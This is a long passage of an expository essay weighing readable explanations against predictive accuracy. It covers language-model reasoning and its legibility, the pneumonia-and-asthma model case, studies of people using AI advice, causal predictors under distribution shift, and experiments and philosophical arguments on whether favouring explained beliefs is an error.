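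Reasoning is sometimes useful because it overrides a pattern that a model has absorbed. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) extended the comparison with human psychology to social stereotypes, which people also pick up from regularities around them. Reasoning reduced the bias in some cases but not others, and the researchers found important limits to the analogy between stereotypes and hidden letter patterns.

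A language model's accuracy often rises as its reasoning gets longer and then falls, according to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey of the field. One explanation is that errors accumulate. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and one wrong step makes the answer wrong, ten steps give the right answer about 90% of the time, and a hundred steps only 37%. Models can catch some of their own mistakes, so the real decline should be slower. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that the best length of reasoning gets shorter as models become more capable, presumably because they can do more in a single step.

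Long reasoning can also be a symptom of difficulty, since models tend to write more when they are struggling. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that models failed more often when they reasoned longer on questions about what other people believe. But limiting the amount of reasoning improved the results, which suggests that the length itself caused at least some of the failures. The models also tended to start from the answer options and look for a way to justify one of them. They did better when they had to reason first and compare their conclusion with the options afterwards. Someone who wants both reasons and accuracy should therefore ask for the reasons before the model sees the answer options.

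### The cost of readable reasoning

Most of these experiments compare written reasoning with none. But a model can also reason at length in text that people find hard to follow, and making that text readable might itself make predictions less accurate.

The Chinese company DeepSeek ran into this while developing its R1 model, released in January 2025. It first trained a version called R1-Zero, mainly by rewarding correct answers. R1-Zero became good at mathematics and programming, but its reasoning was hard to read and often mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. It reported that this slightly lowered performance, but kept the reward because people prefer readable text. In a later test on a smaller model, the reward had little effect on the mathematics score and slightly lowered the programming score.

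This directly measures how much requiring readability lowers performance, and the drop was small. But the requirement was mild, because a passage can be entirely in English and still make no sense to a reader.

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), OpenAI tried a more demanding kind of readability by training a model to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a weaker model could check. People given little time also found these solutions easier to check. However, the model got fewer problems right than one trained only for correct answers, and the researchers called the difference a "legibility tax". A user who would otherwise accept wrong answers without noticing might still prefer the model whose solutions are easier to check.

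Arun Jose studied 14 reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025). Many of them wrote passages that neither people nor other models could follow, then gave a clear final answer. When Jose removed the illegible parts and made the models answer from what was left, accuracy fell by 53%. The drop doesn't show that legible reasoning would have been that much worse, because deleting lines from a finished calculation breaks it even if the writer could have done the whole calculation neatly. When the models answered the same question many times, their more legible attempts were no more or less likely to be right.

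Readability can also matter when one model learns from another. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), Siddhant Bhambri and colleagues trained smaller models on R1's raw reasoning, on summaries of it, on explanations written afterwards, and on step-by-step solutions generated by a program. Training on the raw reasoning produced the most accurate models, but 100 people rated it the hardest of the four to interpret. The summaries may have done worse partly because they left out useful steps, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of readability.

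These studies suggest that making reasoning readable reduces accuracy, but the size of the loss varies between them and probably depends on how demanding the reader is. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, by late 2026, leading models were increasingly solving hard problems without any visible reasoning.

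## Whether explanations make decisions more accurate in use

An explanation that adds nothing to a predictor's test score could still prevent mistakes once the predictor is in use. The test score measures how well the predictor does on familiar kinds of cases when nobody acts on its predictions. When a hospital or bank starts to use it, people may ignore its predictions or follow them too readily, conditions may change, and the decisions themselves may alter the outcomes.

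### Pneumonia and asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example, a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate predictors. Their AUC was 0.86 on one set of records, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, and they led by about 0.02 on another.

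The researchers also tried a method that learns readable rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but it learned a surprising rule that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The rule matched the records. Doctors knew that pneumonia is dangerous for people with asthma, so they usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Caruana (2017) adds in *Transparent ML* that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma would have lost the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

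The neural networks had learned from the same kind of records, so the researchers assumed that they had picked up the same asthma pattern. The team could have fixed that in several ways, such as retraining the networks without the asthma patients, but decided against trying the networks on real patients because nobody could tell what else they had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also get prompt care that lowered their recorded risk, and a network might then advise sending them home. The team instead chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single negative weight that anyone could see and change.

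A test on past records would not have revealed the problem. Suppose 5% of asthma patients die when they get intensive care, and 20% would die at home. A model fitted to the records gives them a risk of 5%, and a doctor who knows about asthma changes it to 20%. The table shows the Brier scores (lower is better) for these patients.

| | On past records (5% die) | If the hospital sends them home (20% die) |
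|---|---|---|
| Original model (predicts 5%) | 0.0475 | 0.1825 |
| Corrected model (predicts 20%) | 0.07 | 0.16 |

On past records, the correction looks like a mistake. Any benchmark that used such records would count it as a loss of accuracy.

### London's reply

The philosopher Alex John London thinks this story is a poor argument for readable models. The ranking was wrong only if the model's job was to estimate each patient's risk before any treatment. Nobody could estimate that risk from the records for many patients, with or without asthma, because every patient's outcome partly reflected the care they had received. A model could use the records to predict who was most likely to die given the usual care, and for that purpose it was correct to rank asthma patients as low risk. A hospital could use such a ranking to find patients who need more than the usual care. London adds that if the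 records had included detailed information about treatment, even a simple model would have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care.

On this view, a hospital should work out which decisions its data can support, test the model on those decisions and use it only for them, much as doctors prescribe a drug for particular conditions. London also warns that people who see a plausible link between two facts in a readable model may treat it as a cause they can act on.

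Caruana (2022) accepts part of this in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, saying that the pneumonia model would suit a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under normal care, which is what the records show.

London is right that the problem was a mismatch between the data and the decision. Someone could have foreseen it without reading any model by asking at the start how hospitals had treated the patients in the records. But they would have learned only that some of the estimated risks were probably too low. The readable rule identified a particular group of patients for whom the error would be dangerous.

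Caruana and colleagues later found more of these hidden problems with a better readable model. They fitted an additive model of the same kind as the EBM to data from 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11% of whom had died. The model showed the asthma pattern again and also gave lower risks to people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they too get earlier and more aggressive care. The 1990s team hadn't noticed the chest pain pattern because its rule-based method had produced no rule about it, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. The neural networks had probably learned the pattern anyway, so the team's worry about hidden problems was reasonable.

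The newer model also lost little accuracy. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for a boosted model. Caruana and colleagues did not rerun the neural network, but its earlier lead of about 0.02 over logistic regression suggests it would have scored about 0.86.

Reading a model only helps with patterns that look wrong, though, and a dangerous pattern can look normal. Suppose another illness doubles the risk of dying from pneumonia, but good care brings the risk back down to average. The model will give that illness a weight near zero, which will not look wrong, and the hospital will send those patients home. Even after the asthma term is removed, the other terms still reflect how patients fared with treatment. Estimating their risk without treatment would require data on untreated patients, and withholding care to collect such data would usually be unethical.

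A large model is also hard to check in full. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, with more than 4,000 terms, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. A doctor can sort the terms by how much each one affects a particular patient's predicted risk, but is unlikely to go through all of them looking for another misleading pattern like the one for asthma.

The case is therefore good evidence that a readable model can expose a dangerous error that a test on past records would miss. It is much weaker evidence that doctors with readable models save more patients, because the neural networks never reached a trial. Since the warning came from a rule in a separate model, a hospital could use readable models to inspect its data and a black box to make the predictions. But the black box may have learned something harmful that the readable model missed, as probably happened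 with chest pain.

### Correcting the data

Readable models can also reveal errors and gaps in the records. Caruana and colleagues noticed that the risk in their pneumonia model barely changed between heart rates of 40 and 120 beats a minute, which seemed odd. They then found that the records contained no heart rates in that range. Staff had apparently regarded all such rates as normal and entered zero instead, the value recorded for 91% of patients.

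The New York manhole project is a stronger example, because the engineers' corrections to the records reportedly made the predictions more accurate. However, Rudin gives no figures for accuracy before and after. There was also no second team using a black-box model, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from readability and how much from talking to engineers who knew the cables.

Corrected data can help a black box too, just as XGBoost benefited from the facts the FICO contest team had prepared. A company could build a readable model, use it to clean the records, and then fit a black box to the result. This would be worthwhile only if the black box predicted better than the readable one on the clean records. Rudin's experience suggests that it often doesn't when the problem is very noisy.

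### A clear formula and an unusual flat

The people who benefited from reading these models were specialists with time to study them and the power to change them. Most people who receive a prediction have a few minutes to decide one case. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a clear model helps in that situation, in four experiments with 3,800 members of the public.

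In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York flats. Some had help from a model that used two facts, the floor area and the number of bathrooms, and others from a model that used eight. About half of the people with each model could see its formula, and the rest saw only its predictions. The researchers chose flats for which both models gave the same price, so these four groups differed only in what they could see of the model. A fifth group had no model. The table gives the average results for ten ordinary flats.

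| Group | Error in guessing the model's price | Distance of own estimate from the model's price | Error in own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two facts, formula visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight facts, formula visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two facts, formula hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight facts, formula hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

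People estimated flat prices much more accurately with any of the models than without one. Those who saw the short formula also understood the model better, as they were far better at guessing its prices. But their own estimates were no more accurate than those of people who couldn't see a formula. They didn't follow the model more closely either, although on these flats people in every group would have been more accurate if they had copied its prices.

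The experiment ended with two flats that had more bathrooms than bedrooms. Both models added $350,000 for each bathroom, so they priced these flats much too high. The researchers expected people who could see the formula to be better at noticing the mistake. One of the flats had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. For this flat, people who saw the formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who didn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment with lower prices more typical of the United States.

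Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula gave people too much to look at, so they paid less attention to the flat. Two further experiments support this. When people made their own estimate before seeing the model, showing them the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes. A message pointing out the unusual flats had the same effect. A bank could use either method, by asking loan officers for their own opinion first or by flagging unusual applications, and neither requires a readable model.

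These experiments don't contradict the pneumonia case, because the participants weren't estate agents, judged one flat at a time, and couldn't fix the formula. An expert who spent an afternoon studying the same formula might well have asked what it would predict for a tiny flat with three bathrooms.

### Ignoring advice and following it too readily

People often fail to make good use of accurate advice. Buijsman (2026) gathers several examples in *Accuracy is not all you need!* In a 2023 experiment by Max Schemmer and colleagues, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, and could change their answers after seeing the verdict of a system that was 86% accurate. They got 55.5% right without the system and 53.9% with it. When they disagreed with it, they kept their own answer 72% of the time.

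If people had changed their minds at random in 28% of disagreements with a system that was right 86% of the time, their score should have risen to about 64%. Their actual score was lower, which is a little puzzling. Either people were more likely to change their minds when the system was wrong than when it was right, or the system was less accurate than usual on the reviews they saw.

People also often trust AI systems too much. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applicants with the help of an AI system. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate made worse decisions than those whose system was 75% accurate. They also spent less time on each application and clicked on less of the material, apparently because they trusted the better system to do the work. In another study, management consultants who used GPT-4 on a business problem that it handled poorly did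 23% worse than consultants who worked without it. Those who first had a short training session on using GPT-4 did even worse.

The usual kinds of explanation mostly haven't helped people avoid either mistake, although they might be expected to show people when to trust the advice. Buijsman cites four studies in which people saw either scores for each input or the changes that would have altered the result, and their decisions improved little or not at all. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone, and adding explanations made no significant difference.

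Buijsman argues that these results show only that current explanations are poor. In some of the studies, people who saw explanations were no better at predicting what the system would do, so they probably hadn't understood it. That is a fair criticism of those studies, but it doesn't apply to the two-fact formula for flats, because people who saw that formula were much better at predicting what the model would do and still made no better decisions.

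Explanations seem to work better when they make an answer easy to check. For example, anyone can follow a route drawn through a maze and see whether it reaches the exit. Buijsman cites two studies, by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues in 2023 and by Sander de Jong and colleagues in 2025, in which explanations designed for easy checking made people less likely to accept wrong advice and improved their results. Such explanations needn't describe how the system found the answer, so the studies support giving people evidence they can check, and only indirectly support helping them understand the model.

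Explanations may also protect people when a system becomes less accurate. In a 2024 study by Nicolas Spatola, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either bare answers or answers with explanations. People who received only answers relied on the chatbot more, which helped while it was accurate. When it began making more mistakes, they still relied on it just as much, and those who had relied on it most did worst. If the study had tested people only while the chatbot was accurate, the explanations would have seemed only to hurt their performance.

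### New places and new patients

Besides a chatbot deteriorating, another kind of change is distribution shift, in which the predictor stays the same but the cases differ. Many researchers have hoped that predictors based on causes would handle distribution shift better than predictors based on mere correlations. Requiring a model to use causes is different from requiring it to be readable, since a scorecard can use facts that don't cause the outcome, and boosted trees, which are hard to read, can be restricted to causes.

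*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of predicting skin cancer. A predictor can rely on causes of the disease, on its symptoms, or on both. If a symptom looks different on different skin tones, a predictor that relies on it may fail in a new population. The causes should have the same effect everywhere, so a predictor that uses only causes should remain valid, but it may not be very accurate because it ignores every symptom.

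Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), studied this question on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They used existing research to sort the inputs for each task. For diabetes, they had 25 facts about each person and counted four as clear causes, including past smoking and education. Others, such as obesity, were arguable causes, because diabetes and its treatment can also affect weight. High blood pressure was one of six facts that diabetes influences. They then built predictors using data from some groups of people and tested them on others.

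In all 16 tasks, the predictors that used every available input were more accurate than those that used only causes, on both familiar and new groups. Limiting the inputs to causes also didn't reduce the drop in accuracy between familiar and new groups. Using effects of the outcome as inputs, along with its causes, made predictions for new groups more accurate. This makes sense if, for example, diabetes raises blood pressure in much the same way in every group, since blood pressure is then a reliable sign of diabetes in new groups too.

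In two of the hospital tasks, the causal predictors used only five of 7,491 inputs, because Nastl and Hardt counted only those five as clear causes. They also tested predictors that used 1,445 inputs that might be causes, but the predictors that used all 7,491 were still more accurate.

Nastl and Hardt say their results do not contradict the theory. The theory guarantees that a causal predictor has the smallest possible worst-case error if conditions can change without limit and the data include all the direct causes. Real changes are usually milder, and real data leave causes out. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal predictors did best only after a large shift.

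In *When Shifts Happen*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues found that boosted trees using only causes were right 81.2% of the time on familiar groups and 69.9% on new ones. With all the inputs, the figures were 85.2% and 77.0%. They attribute the difference to causes missing from the data. Suppose household wealth affects people's health and differs between two regions, but nobody recorded it. Facts that don't cause the illness, such as the type of insurance a person has, can then stand in for wealth and help the predictor adjust.

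Kostin and colleagues consider a hospital that also has a few cases with known outcomes from the new population. The hospital could use its many old records to build several predictors, each with a different set of inputs that might remain valid, and use the new cases to choose between them. For linear models, they prove that the number of new cases needed is inversely proportional to the gap in error between the best predictor and the others. With fewer cases, no method can reliably choose the best predictor, even with unlimited old records. Large shifts tend to produce large gaps, so causal knowledge is most useful when conditions have changed a lot. The success of physical models on record-breaking weather fits this pattern.

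None of this would have solved the asthma problem. Asthma does affect the risk of dying from pneumonia, so a predictor limited to causes would have kept it, with the same misleading weight. The predictor lacked information about how the hospital's decision would change the outcome. Nastl and Hardt's tasks don't test this, because they used existing records and nobody acted on the predictions.

### Judging the final decision

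Buijsman argues that the accuracy that matters in high-risk settings is that of the person using the system, because a person usually makes the final decision. This is a reply to critics of the explanation requirement, who often argue that patients and customers will be better off with a black box if it is more accurate. Buijsman accepts for the sake of argument that outcomes are what count, but objects that these critics measure only the system's own accuracy. The hotel review and recruiter cases show that this can differ greatly from the accuracy of a person using the system.

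This shows that a good test score isn't enough, but not that explanations are the remedy. Buijsman concedes that the evidence for them is limited. A bank might improve its officers' decisions just as much by asking for their opinion first, or by showing them how often they were wrong when they overruled the system.

Buijsman's second argument is that explanations help people correct mistakes. Loan applicants can object to a wrongly recorded income without knowing how the bank's model works, but they need to know its reasoning if they think the bank has drawn the wrong conclusion from the right facts. Developers also need to know why a system failed to stop it from failing again. Over several years, a system that people can correct might become more accurate than one that started out better.

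The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Developers can often diagnose a mistake from the outputs alone. When a Tesla mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, people could guess why without looking inside the network. Buijsman replies that many mistakes are subtler, but admits that explanations may not lead to precise repairs, because developers can do little with a neural network except retrain it. Methods for finding and changing the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour are promising, though the changes can have unintended effects.

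Buijsman also reasons that people probably wouldn't bother explaining important decisions if doing so didn't improve them. But people may explain decisions for other reasons, such as to persuade others or avoid blame. In the ten-month forecasting tournament, holding people accountable for their methods did less for their accuracy than holding them accountable for their results.

Current methods often can't explain black boxes well enough to meet a strict requirement. Rather than banning black boxes, Buijsman proposes giving them roles in which a person can still explain the final decision without referring to the model's workings. For example, a black box could pick out loan applications that deserve a second look, and an officer could then read each file, decide and give reasons. The bank would lose some of the black box's accuracy if the officer often overruled it wrongly, so it would still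 need to measure the results.

### A less accurate system that doctors will use

In medicine, London has called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless something else offsets the risk to patients. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) reply in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that a blanket preference for accurate black boxes could also lead to deaths, because patients benefit only if doctors use a system and interpret it well.

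A less accurate system could lead to better decisions if doctors follow it more often. Suppose doctors are right 80% of the time on their own, a black box 90% and a readable system 87%. If doctors distrust the black box and follow it in only a random half of cases, using their own judgement in the rest, they are right in 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 80 = 85% of cases. If they follow the readable system in a random 90% of cases, they are right in 0.9 × 87 + 0.1 × 80 = 86.3%. In this example, the readable system leads to better decisions as long as doctors follow it in more than about 71% of cases.

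The argument depends on doctors following readable systems considerably more often than opaque ones. Hatherley and colleagues cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a program's advice even after seeing it do well. Experts and people who find a program opaque are especially prone to it. Hatherley and colleagues also cite interviews in which some pathologists said a system needn't be very accurate if it only draws their attention to suspicious areas, because they will examine those areas themselves.

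This evidence is about attitudes more than results. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people shown the short, clear formula expressed more confidence in the model's prices than people shown the long, hidden one, but followed them no more closely. The participants were not doctors and nobody's health was at stake, so the result may not apply in a hospital. But it does show that people's stated preference for readable systems doesn't reliably predict how they will use them.

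Hatherley and colleagues also argue that even if doctors are merely prejudiced against black boxes, a developer who wants a system to help patients has to take the prejudice into account. But a hospital could show doctors how the black box performed on their own past patients, or have it prompt a second opinion when its prediction differs from theirs. If the prejudice weakened, so would the case for accepting lower accuracy. Doctors may also trust a readable system too much and stop checking it, as the recruiters did.

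Hatherley and colleagues cite no trial that compares patients whose doctors used a readable system with those whose doctors used a more accurate black box. They also say there was little evidence at the time that even the most accurate systems had improved patients' health. London wants developers to test medical systems against standard care in trials that measure results patients care about. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to one kind of system or the other would test both positions.

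## Whether preferring explained beliefs is an error of judgement

A doctor who trusts a readable system more than its record warrants is making an error of judgement, even if no patient comes to harm. Some critics of the explanation requirement think people make this error with beliefs in general, giving a belief too much credit because it comes with an explanation or too little because it doesn't.

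Preferring explained beliefs is an error only if people's confidence consistently departs from the evidence in the same direction. Suppose a bank's officers make 2,000 predictions, half of them with an explanation, and feel 80% confident in each. If 80% of each half come true, the officers give explanations the right weight. If only 70% of the explained predictions come true, but 90% of the others do, the officers overrate explained predictions and underrate unexplained ones. A manager who asks for reasons so that customers can contest refusals isn't making this mistake, because that preference isn't about accuracy. Someone who becomes more confident because an explanation contains new evidence isn't making it either.

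### One disease or two

Psychologists usually look for this error by giving people problems with known answers. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to diagnose Treda, an alien with two symptoms who lives on a planet of 750 aliens. One disease causes both symptoms. Two other diseases cause one symptom each, so Treda could instead have both of those. When the students were not told how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease.

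That was a sensible choice, because most diseases are rare. If three unrelated diseases each affect 1% of people, one person in 100 has the first, but only one in 10,000 has both of the others. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) discuss the possibility that people use simplicity as a clue to how probable an explanation is when they don't know the actual probabilities.

Lombrozo then told 144 other students how many aliens had each disease, using different numbers for different groups. In the most extreme case, 50 aliens had the single disease, while 610 and 620 had the other two. Since 610 and 620 add up to 480 more than the whole population, at least 480 aliens must have had both. The pair was therefore about ten times as common as the single disease, but 39% of the students still found the single disease the most satisfying explanation. In a third experiment, 108 students saw pictures of individual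 aliens with and without each disease, instead of totals.

| Single disease compared with the pair | Chose single disease (totals given) | Chose single disease (cases shown) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 times as likely | 94% | 96% |
| Slightly less likely (9 to 10) | 89% | 59% |
| Half as likely | 67% | 56% |
| A tenth as likely | 39% | 41% |

The groups were small, and the 39% is only seven of 18 people, but the two experiments agree fairly well. Lombrozo calculated that the students who saw totals responded to the changing figures about as much as they should have. But their starting point was off, as if they had assumed the single disease was about four times as likely as the pair.

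A person can find an explanation satisfying without believing it, so Lombrozo also asked which explanation was most *likely*. In this test, the single disease was two-thirds as common as the pair, and 46% chose it. In the earlier experiment, 61% had called it the most satisfying at the same odds, but the difference could easily be due to chance. When Lombrozo asked again for the most satisfying explanation but stated how many aliens had each pair of diseases, only 17% chose the single disease. So people seem to rely on simplicity mainly when they would otherwise have to work out a combined probability, and most stop doing so when they are given the number.

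The clearest sign of an error came from the students' memories. Those who had seen individual aliens later estimated how common each disease was. Where the pair was twice as likely as the single disease, students who had chosen the pair estimated the single disease's frequency at 8% on average, close to the true 7%, while students who had chosen the single disease estimated it at 19%. Where the pair was ten times as likely, the estimates were 10% and 29%, though this second gap, taken alone, could be due to chance. Lombrozo concludes that people who had committed themselves to a simple but unlikely explanation remembered the evidence as more favourable to it. Because the students picked their own explanations, a bad memory could instead have led them to their choice. But in that case the overestimates should also have appeared in the groups where the pair was rarer than the single disease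 or only slightly more likely, and they didn't.

People don't always favour simple explanations. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports that, among 544 adults, the preference was strong when two separate effects needed explaining, as in the Treda example, and modest when one or two causes could explain a single effect. In a third arrangement of causes, people preferred the more complex explanation. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation*, point out that simple explanations often fit the data less well, so favouring them isn't always correct. Fürnkranz and Kliegr (2018), in *The Need for Interpretability Biases*, present evidence from online experiments that short rules are often not the best choice for interpretability.

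### Details that make a story seem likelier

An explanation can also make an event seem more probable than it is. A man is at least as likely to have had a heart attack as he is to have had one and be over 55. Yet *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports that 58% of 115 students judged the combination more probable. The share fell to 29% when the question combined one man's heart attack with a different man's age. This suggests that about half of the errors arose because age helps to explain heart attacks.

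Adding a motive had a similar effect. Students read about a convicted smuggler under police investigation and ranked the police's possible conclusions by likelihood. Only 23% thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. When the description said he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police, the figure was 50%, although he could have killed the employee for many other reasons.

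Tversky and Kahneman also asked for forecasts of events in 1983. Students judged how likely a flood was, and 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts, judged two other events. Each person saw only one version of an event.

| Event | Estimate for the event alone | Estimate with a cause added |
|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | 3.1% (an earthquake in California causes it) |
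| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% | 0.47% (and Russia invades Poland) |
| American oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | 0.36% (and oil prices rise dramatically) |

One objection is that people misread the questions. Someone who sees "has had a heart attack" beside the longer description may think it means a heart attack at 55 or younger. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an online essay, argues that this can't explain the forecasts about Poland, because nobody saw both versions. That argument doesn't apply to the heart attack question, where everyone saw both versions. People also make the mistake much less often when they estimate how many people out of a group fit each description.

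Even the forecasts allow a kinder interpretation. Some analysts may not have thought of an invasion of Poland until the question mentioned it. Those who saw the short version would then have given too low an estimate, and those who saw the long version a reasonable one. Explanations are useful if they remind forecasters of possibilities they had missed. But once a loan officer has thought of a borrower losing his job, the officer should not consider it more likely that the borrower will lose his job and default than that the borrower will default for any reason.

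### Overrated understanding

People also misjudge how good their explanations are. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published a series of studies in which people rated, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood things such as zips, flush toilets and helicopters. They then wrote out step by step how some of the devices worked, and answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism. Their ratings fell after each task. The first study had only 16 participants, all graduate students at Yale, but later studies found the same with other groups.

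Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for facts, such as national capitals, and for procedures, such as how to bake biscuits. People can easily check whether they know a capital by trying to name it, but they may go for years without trying to explain a zip. In *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011) examined why the illusion depends on the kind of knowledge.

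*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that people's sense of understanding something often doesn't match their actual understanding, and that philosophers should take seriously the possibility that this affects scientists too. The experiments it relies on tested ordinary people, so its point about scientists is only a suggestion.

People who overestimate how well they understand a zip don't form false beliefs about whether zips work. The illusion matters for prediction if people treat the feeling of understanding as evidence that a prediction is right. A bank can guard against this by asking an officer to write the explanation out in full before deciding how much to rely on it. The studies suggest this would make the officer less sure of the explanation. People who only analyse their reasons can instead become more confident and less accurate, as in the experiments on predicting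 one's own behaviour.

### A bet that the believer must lose

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued in 1989 that giving extra credit to good explanations is irrational in principle. He compared two ways of revising probabilities.

The standard way is Bayes' rule. For each hypothesis, one multiplies its old probability by the chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. One then divides each result by the total, so that the new probabilities add up to 100%. A believer who gives explanations extra credit does the same, but adds a bonus to the best explanation before dividing:

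new probability = (old probability × chance of the evidence + bonus) / total

A coin is equally likely to be heads-heavy, landing heads 60% of the time, or tails-heavy, landing heads 40% of the time. It lands heads, which the heads-heavy hypothesis explains better, so that hypothesis gets a bonus of 0.05.

| | Heads-heavy | Tails-heavy |
|---|---|---|
| Old probability × chance of heads | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 |
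| Bayes' rule | 0.30 / 0.50 = 60% | 0.20 / 0.50 = 40% |
| With the bonus | 0.35 / 0.55 = 63.6% | 0.20 / 0.55 = 36.4% |

A bookmaker who knows that the believer uses the bonus can make money without knowing anything about the coin. Before the toss, the bookmaker offers to pay £60 for a ticket that the believer must redeem for £100 if the coin is heads-heavy. The deal is cancelled if the coin lands tails. The believer thinks this is fair, because the chance that a coin is heads-heavy, given that it lands heads, is 60%. If the coin lands heads, the believer's confidence rises to 63.6%, and the believer will pay the bookmaker £63.64 for an identical ticket. The two tickets cancel out, so the believer loses £3.64 whichever kind of coin it is. A matching pair of bets on the tails-heavy coin produces the same loss if the coin lands tails.

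Van Fraassen learned this kind of argument from the philosopher David Lewis. The believer sells something for £60 while already planning to buy it back for more. Even if no one gambles, this shows that the believer's plan for learning doesn't fit their own probabilities.

The example also meets the test for an error of judgement. If somebody repeated the procedure 1,000 times, about 500 coins would land heads, and about 300 of those, or 60%, would be heads-heavy. Anyone who is 63.6% confident that a coin that landed heads is heads-heavy is therefore slightly overconfident each time.

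### Reaching the truth sooner

The philosopher Igor Douven has defended the bonus for years. In *The Ecological Rationality of Explanatory Reasoning*, Douven (2020) answers the betting argument by comparing the bonus to eating out, which costs more than cooking at home but may be worth the money. He argues that the bonus offers speed in return.

Douven simulated coins that could have any of eleven chances of landing heads, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. At first, all eleven hypotheses were equally likely. He compared Bayes' rule with a rule that, after each toss, added a bonus of 0.05 to the hypothesis closest to the share of heads so far. For each kind of coin, he ran 1,000 sequences of 500 tosses and recorded when the probability of the true hypothesis first passed 90%. It usually passed 90% in fewer tosses under the rule with the bonus. For a coin that always lands heads, Douven counted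 14 tosses with the bonus and 23 without it.

The bonus often goes to a false hypothesis, though. A fair coin has about a 25% chance of landing heads exactly five times in ten, so after ten tosses some other hypothesis gets the bonus about 75% of the time. Probabilities revised with the bonus had worse Brier scores for most of the coins, but the differences were not statistically significant.

Speed is also a weak test by itself. Someone could ignore the first nine tosses and, after the tenth, become certain that the coin's chance of heads equals the share of heads so far. Whenever this person is right, they are right at the tenth toss, which is sooner than is usual under either of Douven's rules. But with a fair coin they are wrong about three times out of four and, being certain, never find out.

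Douven's best reply is that the right balance between speed and accuracy depends on the situation. In another simulation, doctors in an intensive care unit received one test result at a time, and each patient became more likely to die over time. The right treatment reduced the risk and a wrong one increased it. Doctors treated a patient as soon as they were 90% confident of a diagnosis. At the start, 50 of the 200 doctors used Bayes' rule, 50 used the bonus, and the rest used one of two other ways of rewarding good explanations. After every doctor had treated 100 patients, Douven removed the half who had saved the fewest patients and replaced them with copies of the others. He repeated this for 100 generations and ran the simulation 100 times.

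Doctors who used Bayes' rule always died out. The bonus was the most common method by the end, and the surviving doctors who used it had bonuses of about 0.01, a fifth of the one in the coin simulation. The starting bonuses were random and averaged about 0.125, and many doctors died out early because their bonuses were too large.

This result depends on the rule that doctors must wait until they are 90% confident before treating. If waiting is dangerous, a sensible doctor would treat earlier. The bonus made the doctors treat earlier by inflating their confidence, but a doctor could instead keep an accurate estimate and treat at 80% or 85%. Mathematicians and philosophers have proved that people who choose the option with the best expected result should expect to do at least as well with Bayes' rule as with any other. In the simulation, the doctors' starting probabilities matched the way Douven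 picked the patients' conditions. A doctor who used Bayes' rule, knew the risks of waiting and chose the best moment to treat would therefore have saved at least as many patients, on average, as any rival with the same information.

Douven could answer that real people can't do these calculations, and that a small bonus may be a good substitute. Some evidence supports this. Douven and the philosopher Jonah Schupbach drew ten balls in front of each participant from one of two urns. One contained 30 black balls and 10 white, and the other 15 black and 25 white. After each ball, participants judged how well each urn would explain the draws and how likely it was that the balls came from the first urn. Their ratings of the explanations helped predict their probability judgements even after the researchers accounted for the correct probabilities. So people seem to give explanations extra weight,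 but a later analysis found that those who gave them more weight tended to be more accurate.

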